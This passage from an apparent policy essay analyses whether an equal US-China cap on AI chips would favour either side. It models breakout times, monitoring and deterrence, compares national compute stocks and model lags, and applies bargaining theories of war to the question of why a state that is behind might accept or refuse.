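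An equal cap would probably undo only the restriction on chips. A licence rule that keeps Chinese companies below 750 H100s per data centre would make little sense under a treaty that entitles China to as many chips as the United States. American companies could still block distillation and publish less, and they would have a stronger reason to do so once chips no longer protected their lead. If they halved diffusion, the follower in the example would still end up 5.5 months behind, even with its chips.

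### When AI systems do the research

Equal chips give both sides equal machine labour only if their models are equally good. Gan's capability scale runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and Gan assumes that research at the top is ten times as fast as at the bottom for the same compute. A leader with a better model would therefore do research faster even with equal chips and equally talented staff, which would tend to widen the gap. With Gan's fitted values and constant compute, this effect would widen a small gap by about 2.8% a month at the bottom of the scale, while diffusion would close it by 10.6%. The two rates become equal a little past the midpoint of the scale, and beyond that point the lead grows without a fixed limit. Sytsma finds the same division between leads that fade and leads that compound, and adds that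 a lead can compound even without AI that speeds up its own improvement, if wide use of AI produces enough data and experience to outpace diffusion. An equal cap therefore gives the follower a better chance of catching up if it is signed while people still do most of the research than if it is signed after AI has taken over.

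## Who could break out first, and who would have time to respond?

An agreement could collapse before the gap in methods has had time to close. A state might secretly start a forbidden project, or openly take its chips out of the inspectors' control and put them all to work. Either way, its breakout time depends on its methods as well as its hardware:

breakout time = effective compute needed ÷ (A × operations its chips perform per month).

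If both states hold the same chips, the number of operations cancels out, and their breakout times differ by the ratio of A alone.

### Breakout with equal chips

In the earlier example, the leader is six months ahead and its methods are 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. If the follower needs 12 months to break out, the leader needs about seven. If inspectors take eight months to detect cheating, they would catch the follower four months before it broke out, but they would not catch the leader until about a month after it had done so.

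The result depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If they improve 1.57-fold a year, the lowest estimate in the earlier table, the leader would need 9.6 months to break out, and the same inspections could stop both states. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the leader would need 3.8 months.

The formula probably understates the leader's advantage, because it assumes both states start from nothing. A real leader would start from a stronger model, and its researchers would keep improving their methods during the breakout. But if the leader's best methods are effective only in large training runs, they would help it less in a small hidden facility.

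Detecting a breakout is useful only if the other state can respond. Racing would not help the follower, which would finish five months after the leader even if both started on the same day. The leader could win a race only if it discovered the follower's project within about five months. If it discovered the project only after eight months, it would also need a way to stop it.

Plan A would let each state respond to a breakout by disabling the other's compute. According to Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, since both would lose their data centres and the cheating state could copy out its models and methods first.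 China, as the follower, has another reason for doubt, because each country would keep a reserve of chips in proportion to its holdings before the deal, and mutual destruction would therefore cut China's compute from about half of America's to about a tenth.

### Why a chip count misses the difference

Inspectors who count chips would find no difference between the two states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Each data centre would then keep a record of its work, and inspectors would check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. But the number of chip-hours such a run needs depends on A.

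Suppose each state has 100,000 H100s and inspectors cannot account for 1% of each state's chip-hours. Over a year, at half of peak speed, the missing hours could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the follower's methods, the follower can't train it on those hours. The leader can, because its better algorithms make the same hours equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the inspectors' figures for the two states would be the same.

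Negotiators could base the threshold on the best methods anyone has, but the leading state may be the only one that knows how good those methods are. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, detecting hidden capacity is the task most likely to fail as better methods lower the threshold.

Even when breakout takes many years, the leader can get there much sooner than the follower. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by Plan A's forecasters that a state hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the follower needed ten years, a leader with the same number of hidden chips would need less than six, according to the formula.

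### When the follower has the leader's compute

Equal chips also put the leader at risk. Gan models an agreement under which both states stop improving their AI and one of them might secretly resume. Such an agreement is stricter than a chip cap, which lets both keep improving, but the model can show how much time a leader loses when its rival gains hardware.

The table shows the steps between Gan's main case, in which the follower takes 12 months to catch up, and the case in which the follower has as much compute as the leader. The follower starts six months behind in all five rows. The equivalent-compute column applies Gan's square-root rule and attributes the whole difference in research speed to chips.

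| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research, relative to leader's | Equivalent share of leader's compute | Catch-up time at start (months) | Catch-up time after a 24-month pause (months) | Monitoring needed at start, relative to main case | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
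| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | never |
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 | never |

The last row leaves out diffusion and differences in talent. A real follower would catch up faster by copying the leader, and more slowly if its researchers were weaker.

The constant-speed example from the discussion of diffusion includes both effects. In that example, the follower's catch-up time falls from about 12 months to 6.1 when it builds up to the leader's stock. If the pause begins only after the gap has settled at its new width of 2.8 units, the catch-up time is about 3.4 months. A leader that accepts equal chips first and a pause later would therefore have less time to respond than one that accepts both together.

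Being overtaken may not be decisive, though. In Gan's main case, the leader could wait out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the first day, and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower would have passed the paused leader long before, but its research would be too slow to reach that level first. Equal compute changes this, because by Gan's formula a follower with the leader's research capacity would get there in about 20 months, while the leader was still waiting.

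### How much monitoring each side will pay for

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times per month that it would expose a secret project. If the other state has a response window of *w* months, the chance of exposure in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, monitoring must satisfy

m ≥ 0.383/w,

where 0.383 expresses how tempting it is to cheat, given Gan's illustrative payoffs. The required monitoring is therefore inversely proportional to the window, which is why a follower that catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0 takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter.

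With a 12-month window, deterrence needs only 0.032 exposures a month, or one every 31 months on average, which gives just a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter cheating in the model because a state that is caught falls back into a race it would rather avoid. But a government may care more about whether its rival's breakout would succeed than about whether the rival would find it worth the risk. Keeping the chance of success below 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either state would accept in the example.

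Neither state will accept monitoring if the burden exceeds what it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, that limits monitoring to 0.0556 exposures a month. The shortest window in which this much monitoring still deters cheating is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. A catch-up time of 4.4 months is shorter than that, so no agreement can start.

Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the amount each side will buy and cuts the critical window to 3.45 months, so an agreement becomes possible again. But it would not last, because with Gan's formula and compute growth, the follower's catch-up time would drop below 3.45 months after about five months.

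The same test applies to cheating by the leader. Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond. The leader in the first example could break out in about seven months, so it would barely pass, and any delay in the follower's response would rule out the agreement.

If the follower closed the gap completely, either state could pull ahead as soon as it cheated. An agreement would then depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan finds that, at the original monitoring cost, an agreement cannot start if a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive. If a decisive lead takes nine months, the agreement lasts until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4.

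All these results assume that a state that discovers cheating will want to restart its own programme. If governments believed that a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, as it does in Gan's simulated scenario, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

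### Growing compute and fixed chip stocks

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. The visible gap in capability stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more hardware and catches up faster. In the main case, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The agreement fails at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below the critical window. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement fails at month 10.9.

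The follower also loses time to respond. When Gan lets the leader's secret project benefit from growing compute, that time shrinks from 12 months to 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. It shrinks faster because a leader that breaks out relies entirely on its own research, which speeds up as compute grows, while much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which doesn't speed up with compute.

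Forethought considers far larger growth in total compute, which under Plan A would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The forecasters estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) about five times as fast. From this, Forethought calculates that an explosion would run 25 times as fast if Plan A collapsed in 2033. A process that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks, so inspections that take months would be too slow to help.

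A cap that rose every year to allow for new chips would have the same problem, even if both states always held equal amounts. Freezing the stock would avoid it, because with no growth, Gan's formula gives a follower with as much compute as the leader a catch-up time of about 5.1 months on every date. That would be long enough for an agreement to hold throughout the pause if monitoring cost half as much.

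This works only if methods also stop improving, which Barnett's findings make unlikely. If methods kept improving threefold a year on a fixed stock of chips, the follower's breakout time in the first example would fall from 12 months to four after a year, and the leader's from seven to 2.3. The follower's time would drop below eight months in less than five months, and inspections that took eight months would then stop neither state. A ban on using new methods wouldn't solve this if researchers could still develop them, because a state could start using them all on the day it broke the agreement.

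Forethought nevertheless leans towards freezing hardware first and letting methods advance slowly, partly because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them. It acknowledges that methods leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. To limit this, it suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale and designing them together with the approved chips, so that they run badly on other chips.

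### Why the two sides would want different terms

With equal chips, the leader's better methods would let it break out sooner, so the follower would want inspections fast enough to catch that breakout, or more chips than the leader to make up for its own weaker methods. The leader would face a rival whose hardware had greatly increased, so it would want the follower to hold fewer chips, or to receive them only after the monitoring had been shown to work.

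These demands pull the cap in opposite directions. For both states to have the same breakout time in the first example, the follower would need about 1.7 times the leader's chips. But in Gan's formula without diffusion, at the original monitoring cost, an agreement can't start if a follower six months behind has more than about 36% of the leader's compute. Equal chips meet neither condition. If the monitoring cost were halved, the limit would rise to nearly 1.8 times the leader's compute, and both demands could be met on the day the pause began.

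## Which side would an equal cap favour between the United States and China?

Compared with the current situation, an equal cap would favour China, because the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power. US companies also make the strongest models, but it is less clear that the United States leads in methods, because a country with so many more chips could stay ahead without better ones.

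### How many chips each side has

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about 3 to 1 to about 10 to 1, mainly because they measure different things. The lowest ratio comes from counting chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The forecast probably overstated China's total. It assumed that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make 1.9 million chips across 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI now estimates Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000.

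A simple count also treats all chips as equal, and Chinese chips are much weaker. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, about four times as many. But the average Huawei chip has about 0.6 times the computing power of an H100, while the average Nvidia chip has about 3.9 times. Huawei's expected output is therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, roughly 25 times as much. The gap between the two countries' total stocks is smaller than this because China also has Nvidia chips.

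ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. It ignores memory and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest, because their software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports a RAND estimate that the American advantage could be as much as tenfold, but that estimate covers only high-performance clusters, which are part of the total stock.

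All these figures are incomplete. Smugglers may have brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, implying a total of around two million. Some published counts, including Epoch AI's own estimates of who owns the world's chips, leave out smuggled chips. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI's smuggling figures do not cover. A treaty that counted chips by territory would not count these as China's either.

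### How concentrated the chips are

The gap between the two countries' largest data centres is proportionally wider than the gap between their national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than half of China's total at the end of 2025.

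Horinger reached its present size in August 2026. The world's largest site was that size two years earlier, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since then. It projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If the record keeps growing at the same pace, that will be only about 3% of the largest site's total.

CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the American leaders. It expects Beijing to pool its chips and thinks China could eventually match clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips. Horinger is well short of that size, but a national stock of two million H100-equivalents would be enough to reach it.

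An equal national cap would make it more important for each country to pool its chips. American chips are spread among competing companies, so if China concentrated its allowance in one project and the United States did not, China could carry out the larger training run.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, has found similar gaps. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2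 matched an American model only four months older.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some non-public ones, which developers could not easily have trained for. Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public text ranking in July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

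Broader comparisons tend to put the two countries closer together. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China's models as equal to those of a group made up of the G7 and other countries, but call that group dominant in chips and cloud computing. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. Such a gap can be small simply because both models score near the top of an easy test.

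A lag in months can also mislead when progress is uneven. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months, or eight points, behind on its capabilities index. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year that it reports, gaining eight points would take almost seven months.

In late November 2026, Ahmed gave a figure of up to nine months as a warning about what may happen as American restrictions take effect, so it belongs at the upper end of the estimates for today.

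### Inferring the gap in methods

Dividing the total gap in effective compute by the gap in chips gives an estimate of the gap in methods. The total gap can be estimated from the lag. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, methods improve by a factor of r, and China is m months behind, then

E₁/E₂ = (g × r)^(m/12),

where state 1 is the United States. The gap in methods is

A₁/A₂ = (g × r)^(m/12) ÷ (C₁/C₂).

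Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If American compute grew at that rate and methods improved threefold a year, American effective compute grew about tenfold a year. If China lags by seven months, the United States then has 3.8 times China's effective compute. With seven times the chips, the United States would have an A only 0.54 times China's, so China would be getting nearly twice as much from each unit of compute.

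The table repeats the calculation for other inputs. A figure above 1 in the last three columns means the United States is ahead per unit of compute.

| Lag (months) | Improvement in methods per year | Total gap, E₁/E₂ | A₁/A₂ if chip gap is 3 to 1 | A₁/A₂ if chip gap is 7 to 1 | A₁/A₂ if chip gap is 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3× | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 10× | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
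| 7 | 3× | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 10× | 7.7 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3× | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 10× | 13.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The 3 to 1 column is misleading because it counts a weak Chinese chip as equal to a strong American one, so China's weaker hardware makes its methods look worse than they are. In the other two columns, China is ahead per unit of compute in nine of the twelve cases.

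Figures for individual models support the same conclusion. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, and each took just under 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The Chinese model scored 5.6 points higher. GPT-5 scored 4.7 points more than the Chinese model but used perhaps 14 times as much compute, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Comparisons of single models can be unrepresentative, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 showed, and gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's best model. Still, these comparisons give no sign of a large American lead in efficiency.

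### Why the result may flatter China

Distillation is the main reason to doubt the calculation. A Chinese developer that trains on answers from an American model benefits from American research and chips, but the calculation counts the gain as the result of Chinese methods. Distillation can work with few answers. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

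Suppose China would be 12 months behind without American models to copy. The total gap would then be a factor of about 10 if methods improve threefold a year and 33 if they improve tenfold. Dividing by a chip gap of 7 to 1 leaves the United States ahead in methods by a factor of 1.4 to 4.7. Adding five months to the assumed lag therefore changes a probable Chinese lead per chip into an American one.

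Nobody has established how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) treat distillation as one of several ways China derives capabilities from the United States, along with smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. They separate these capabilities from homegrown ones, which come from China's own compute, talent and data. They think the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The effect of an equal cap depends partly on whether China could still draw on American models while the cap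 was in force.

National totals can also be the wrong measure of chips. Epoch AI says most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so the best American model may have much less than seven times the compute behind the best Chinese one. If the true ratio were 4 to 1, the seven-month example with threefold progress would imply that the two countries have almost equally good methods. If it were 14 to 1, the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger, China would be getting nearly four times as much from each unit of compute as the United States does. Chips rented abroad lower the true ratio by giving Chinese developers compute that the national figures miss, while poor Chinese software raises it because China's chips deliver less than their rating.

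There is less evidence on talent. According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, China accounted for 41% of top AI publications, while the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30. Papers are a poor guide to who has the best methods, because companies keep many of their most valuable findings secret. American companies have an advantage in hiring because they have more revenue. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. None of these figures measures how productive each country's researchers would be with the same hardware.

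An American lead in algorithms is therefore plausible but unproven. If there is no such lead, the objection that an equal cap would entrench an American advantage fails, and the cap could put China ahead.

### What parity would be worth to China

If both countries were capped at China's present level, the United States would give up about 86% of its compute. If China built up to the American level, its stock would grow about sevenfold. In either case, if China is seven months behind, the American advantage in effective compute would shrink from 3.8–7.7 times to 0.5–1.1 times. Even if China would be 12 months behind without distillation, parity would cut the gap to a seventh of its size.

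China would still have to make or buy those chips. Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which about 12 million are American. At Huawei's 2026 rate of production, China would need nearly 12 years to match the American stock, even if that stock stopped growing. Imports would be much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China would therefore gain from a low cap immediately, but from a high cap only slowly unless the deal also let it buy American chips.

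Without a deal, the hardware gap will probably widen for several years. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of computing power to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company has to rely on Chinese-made memory. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that to only about 11%. Tao cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that China's total AI computing capacity will grow 2.7-fold between the end of 2025 and 2028, or about 39% a year. Worldwide, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

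The calculation could change after 2030, when Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked layers of logic, which fit in more transistors without more advanced manufacturing equipment. Goujon and colleagues already rate China ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials. If China also learned to make competitive chips in large numbers, it might build more data centres than the United States. If it would eventually hold twice the American stock without a treaty, an equal cap at the American level would halve the compute it could have.

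Sources disagree about when China will be able to make the most advanced chips. CSIS reports that Huawei was aiming for volume production by 2027 with extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology used to print them. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own machines for this before the end of the decade. CSIS also warns against assuming that China must follow the American path, and points to electric vehicles, where Chinese companies took the lead without first mastering petrol engines. A Chinese government that expects a breakthrough soon would value parity less than one that accepts Epoch AI's forecast. It would also have reason to prefer a cap that expires, which would give it parity now and still let it try to pull ahead later.

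### What each side says it wants

Chinese commentators have already described American calls for restraint as an attempt to keep China behind. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Amodei also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and crack down on distillation. Qi (2026) collected Chinese reactions in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*. The telecoms expert Ma Jihua argued that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no American company would slow down itself. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them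 an overwhelming edge.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was less specific. He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development.

These reactions suggest that Beijing would refuse a slowdown that left American chip controls in place. They are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to an equal cap, which would remove the hardware advantage that those controls protect. An American observer, Mozilla's chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian, shares some of the suspicion about motives. He told Axios that American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models, a field that Chinese companies lead, unless they saw those models as a serious threat.

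American critics of parity argue that China might welcome limits because it is behind, and Astral Codex Ten lists this among China's reasons to sign Plan A. Many in Washington object to any limit that might let China catch up. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead of China.

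Others want to preserve the compute lead in particular, and an equal cap would defeat their aims. CFR argues for keeping the restrictions on H200 exports because the chips would help Chinese laboratories close the gap in models and let China build data centres abroad that compete with American ones. CSIS sees export controls as a way to raise the amount of hardware needed to compete until China can no longer assemble enough.

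### What the two governments have discussed

Official talks in 2026 dealt with narrower subjects. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials complained about distillation, according to AsiaOne. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders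 had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

The two governments announced no limit on chips, training runs or research. According to the Business Times, the new American restrictions on overseas computing started on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific summit that had brought Trump to Shenzhen.

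## When would a state that is behind accept?

A state that is behind judges an equal chip cap against what would happen without a deal. It can therefore have good reason to sign even though it would stay behind, if a race would leave it further behind. If it expects racing to narrow the gap more than the agreement would, it can also have good reason to refuse.

### What the follower compares

The payoffs in Gan's model can express this comparison. Y is the value a state puts on surviving, apart from any say in what happens afterwards, and Z is the extra value of full strategic control. A catastrophe destroys both. Cooperation pays

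(1 − p₀)(Y + sZ) − d,

and racing pays

(1 − p₂)(Y + s′Z) − c.

Here p₀ and p₂ are the chances of catastrophe under a deal and in a race, d and c are the costs of pausing and of racing, and s and s′ are the follower's shares of control in each case. Gan gives a state the same share in both. Separating them allows a deal to improve or worsen the follower's position. The follower accepts if

s′ ≤ [(1 − p₀)(Y + sZ) + c − d] ÷ [(1 − p₂)Z] − Y/Z.

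Gan's illustrative values are Y = 1, Z = 4, p₀ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.4, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2. If the deal gives the follower 30% of control (s = 0.3), cooperation is worth 1.78 to it and racing is worth 2.4s′ − 0.2, where s′ is the share of control it expects from racing. The follower accepts unless it expects that share to be more than about 83%. If it estimates the danger of racing at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the threshold falls to about 56%.

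The table gives the largest share a state can expect from racing and still accept. "Any" means the state would accept even if it were certain to win full control by racing.

| Difference between a race and a deal | Share under deal 0.2 | Share under deal 0.3 | Share under deal 0.5 | Share under deal 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger 0.4 against 0.1, and racing costs 0.6 more | 0.68 | 0.83 | any | any |
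| Danger 0.2 against 0.1, and racing costs 0.6 more | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.78 | any |
| Equal danger, but racing costs 0.6 more | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Equal danger and equal cost | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

No evidence supports these particular values, as Gan acknowledges for Y and Z. The table is more useful for showing which beliefs matter. A government that thinks racing is very dangerous will accept a much smaller share than it hopes to win by racing. A government that thinks racing and the deal are equally dangerous and costly will accept only if the deal gives it at least as much control as racing would.

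An equal chip cap probably belongs in the lower rows, because Gan wrote the payoffs for a mutual pause, and a cap would reduce danger and spending by less. If the follower also has to pay for monitoring, at the cost each side bears at the start of Gan's main example, the 83% threshold falls to about 47%.

Even in the bottom row, a follower that also has fewer chips could accept, because parity in chips should increase its share of control. A follower with more chips would usually need to expect the caps to reduce danger or cost. But how a lead in AI translates into a share of control is unknown. If a lead of a few months were enough to win everything, even greatly narrowing the gap might barely improve the follower's position.

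### Does being behind matter in itself?

A government might care more about its rank than about what it gains. Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative rather than absolute gains, and have often treated it as a basic preference that some theories attribute to states and others don't. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, uses a simple game to argue that the concern depends on the constraints states face, so states with the same goals may cooperate in one setting and worry about relative gains in another.

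If the leader could use its advantage under a chip cap to coerce the follower, the follower would have to care about the gap between them even if it wanted only security. The same gap would matter less if the follower could still defend itself.

A strong concern for control does not rule out a deal either. If the follower valued only control, it would accept when

s′ ≤ s(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₂).

The two states compete for shares of control, but neither has any control after a catastrophe. If the state that is behind gets a 30% share under the deal, the threshold is 45% when racing has a 0.4 probability of catastrophe and about 34% when the probability is 0.2.

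*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects to the distinction between absolute and relative gains, because any division of a good is relative. It cites the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. India lost relative to what it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. A state that is behind and wants to overtake the leader would similarly count a cap as a loss.

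But India's wishes are weak evidence of what it could have obtained without the agreement. Powell (1996) argues that the risk of war depends on how far the existing division of benefits differs from the distribution of power. A state that already has roughly what it could win by force would gain too little from fighting to make war worthwhile. Likewise, a state that is behind has little reason to reject an unequal deal if a race would leave it with about the same share.

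### Why states refuse deals that would benefit both

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when a settlement could spare them the losses of war. Suppose one state has a 70% chance of winning a disputed territory, and war would cause each side losses equal to 10% of the territory's value. Any division that gives the stronger state between 60% and 80% is better for both than fighting. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to agree: they have private information that they want to conceal or exaggerate, or they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain.

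Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but explaining the plan to Russian leaders would have helped them defeat it.

Rivals in AI have a similar problem. A leader can claim to have better private methods, but proving it may mean revealing them. A follower can claim to be close to a breakthrough, but the leader has reason to suspect a bluff. If both states expect 80% of control from a race and put its danger at 0.2, each demands at least 52% in a deal, so they cannot agree. If both put the danger at 0.4, each would accept 28%, so they can agree despite their mistaken optimism.

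### If the leader rewrites the terms

A follower may accept a 30% share and still fear that the leader will later demand more. Fearon shows how this fear can lead a declining state to attack. A rival that is about to become stronger would like to promise moderation in return for peace, but once it is stronger it will have an incentive to demand better terms. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight at once, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

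Fearon uses Russia's rise before 1914 as an example. Russia might have gained by promising not to threaten Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the First World War by itself, though it made Germany more willing to risk war.

Conceding is more dangerous when it means giving up a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A state with worse algorithms but more chips than its rival would face a similar choice, because an equal cap would require it to give up the chips that protect it from the rival's next demand.

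Suppose the deal promises the follower 30% of control, but the follower expects the leader to cut this to 10%. If racing carries a danger of 0.2, the follower accepts only if it expects 33% or less from racing. The threshold would be 56% if it expected no cut, and 44% if it saw a one in two chance of one.

The follower can leave the agreement and race, which limits what the leader can demand. In Fearon's model, the stronger state demands the most that the other will accept, which depends on what the other could still get by fighting. A follower that keeps its own chips and skilled researchers is better protected than one that depends on the leader's hardware or goodwill. Written guarantees help less if the leader can break them without losing anything.

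One objection to Fearon's theory is that it predicts too much conflict. Governments always have secrets and can never fully commit to keeping their promises, yet they often reach agreements. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon also accepts that conditions that are always present cannot explain why one negotiation fails and another succeeds. His theory can identify what would make it reasonable for a state that is behind to refuse, but it cannot predict whether Beijing or Washington would sign.

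### If the cap ends after the gap has grown

The follower's other fear is that the cap will collapse when it is in a worse position to race. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power must be to make a state fight now. Let p be the rising state's present chance of winning a war, Δ the increase it expects, and d the fraction of the disputed value that war would destroy (not the cost of pausing, as above). By fighting now, the declining state expects

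(1 − p)(1 − d).

If it waits, it must offer its stronger rival what the rival could gain by fighting, which leaves it with

1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

When the states care enough about the future, fighting now is better if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

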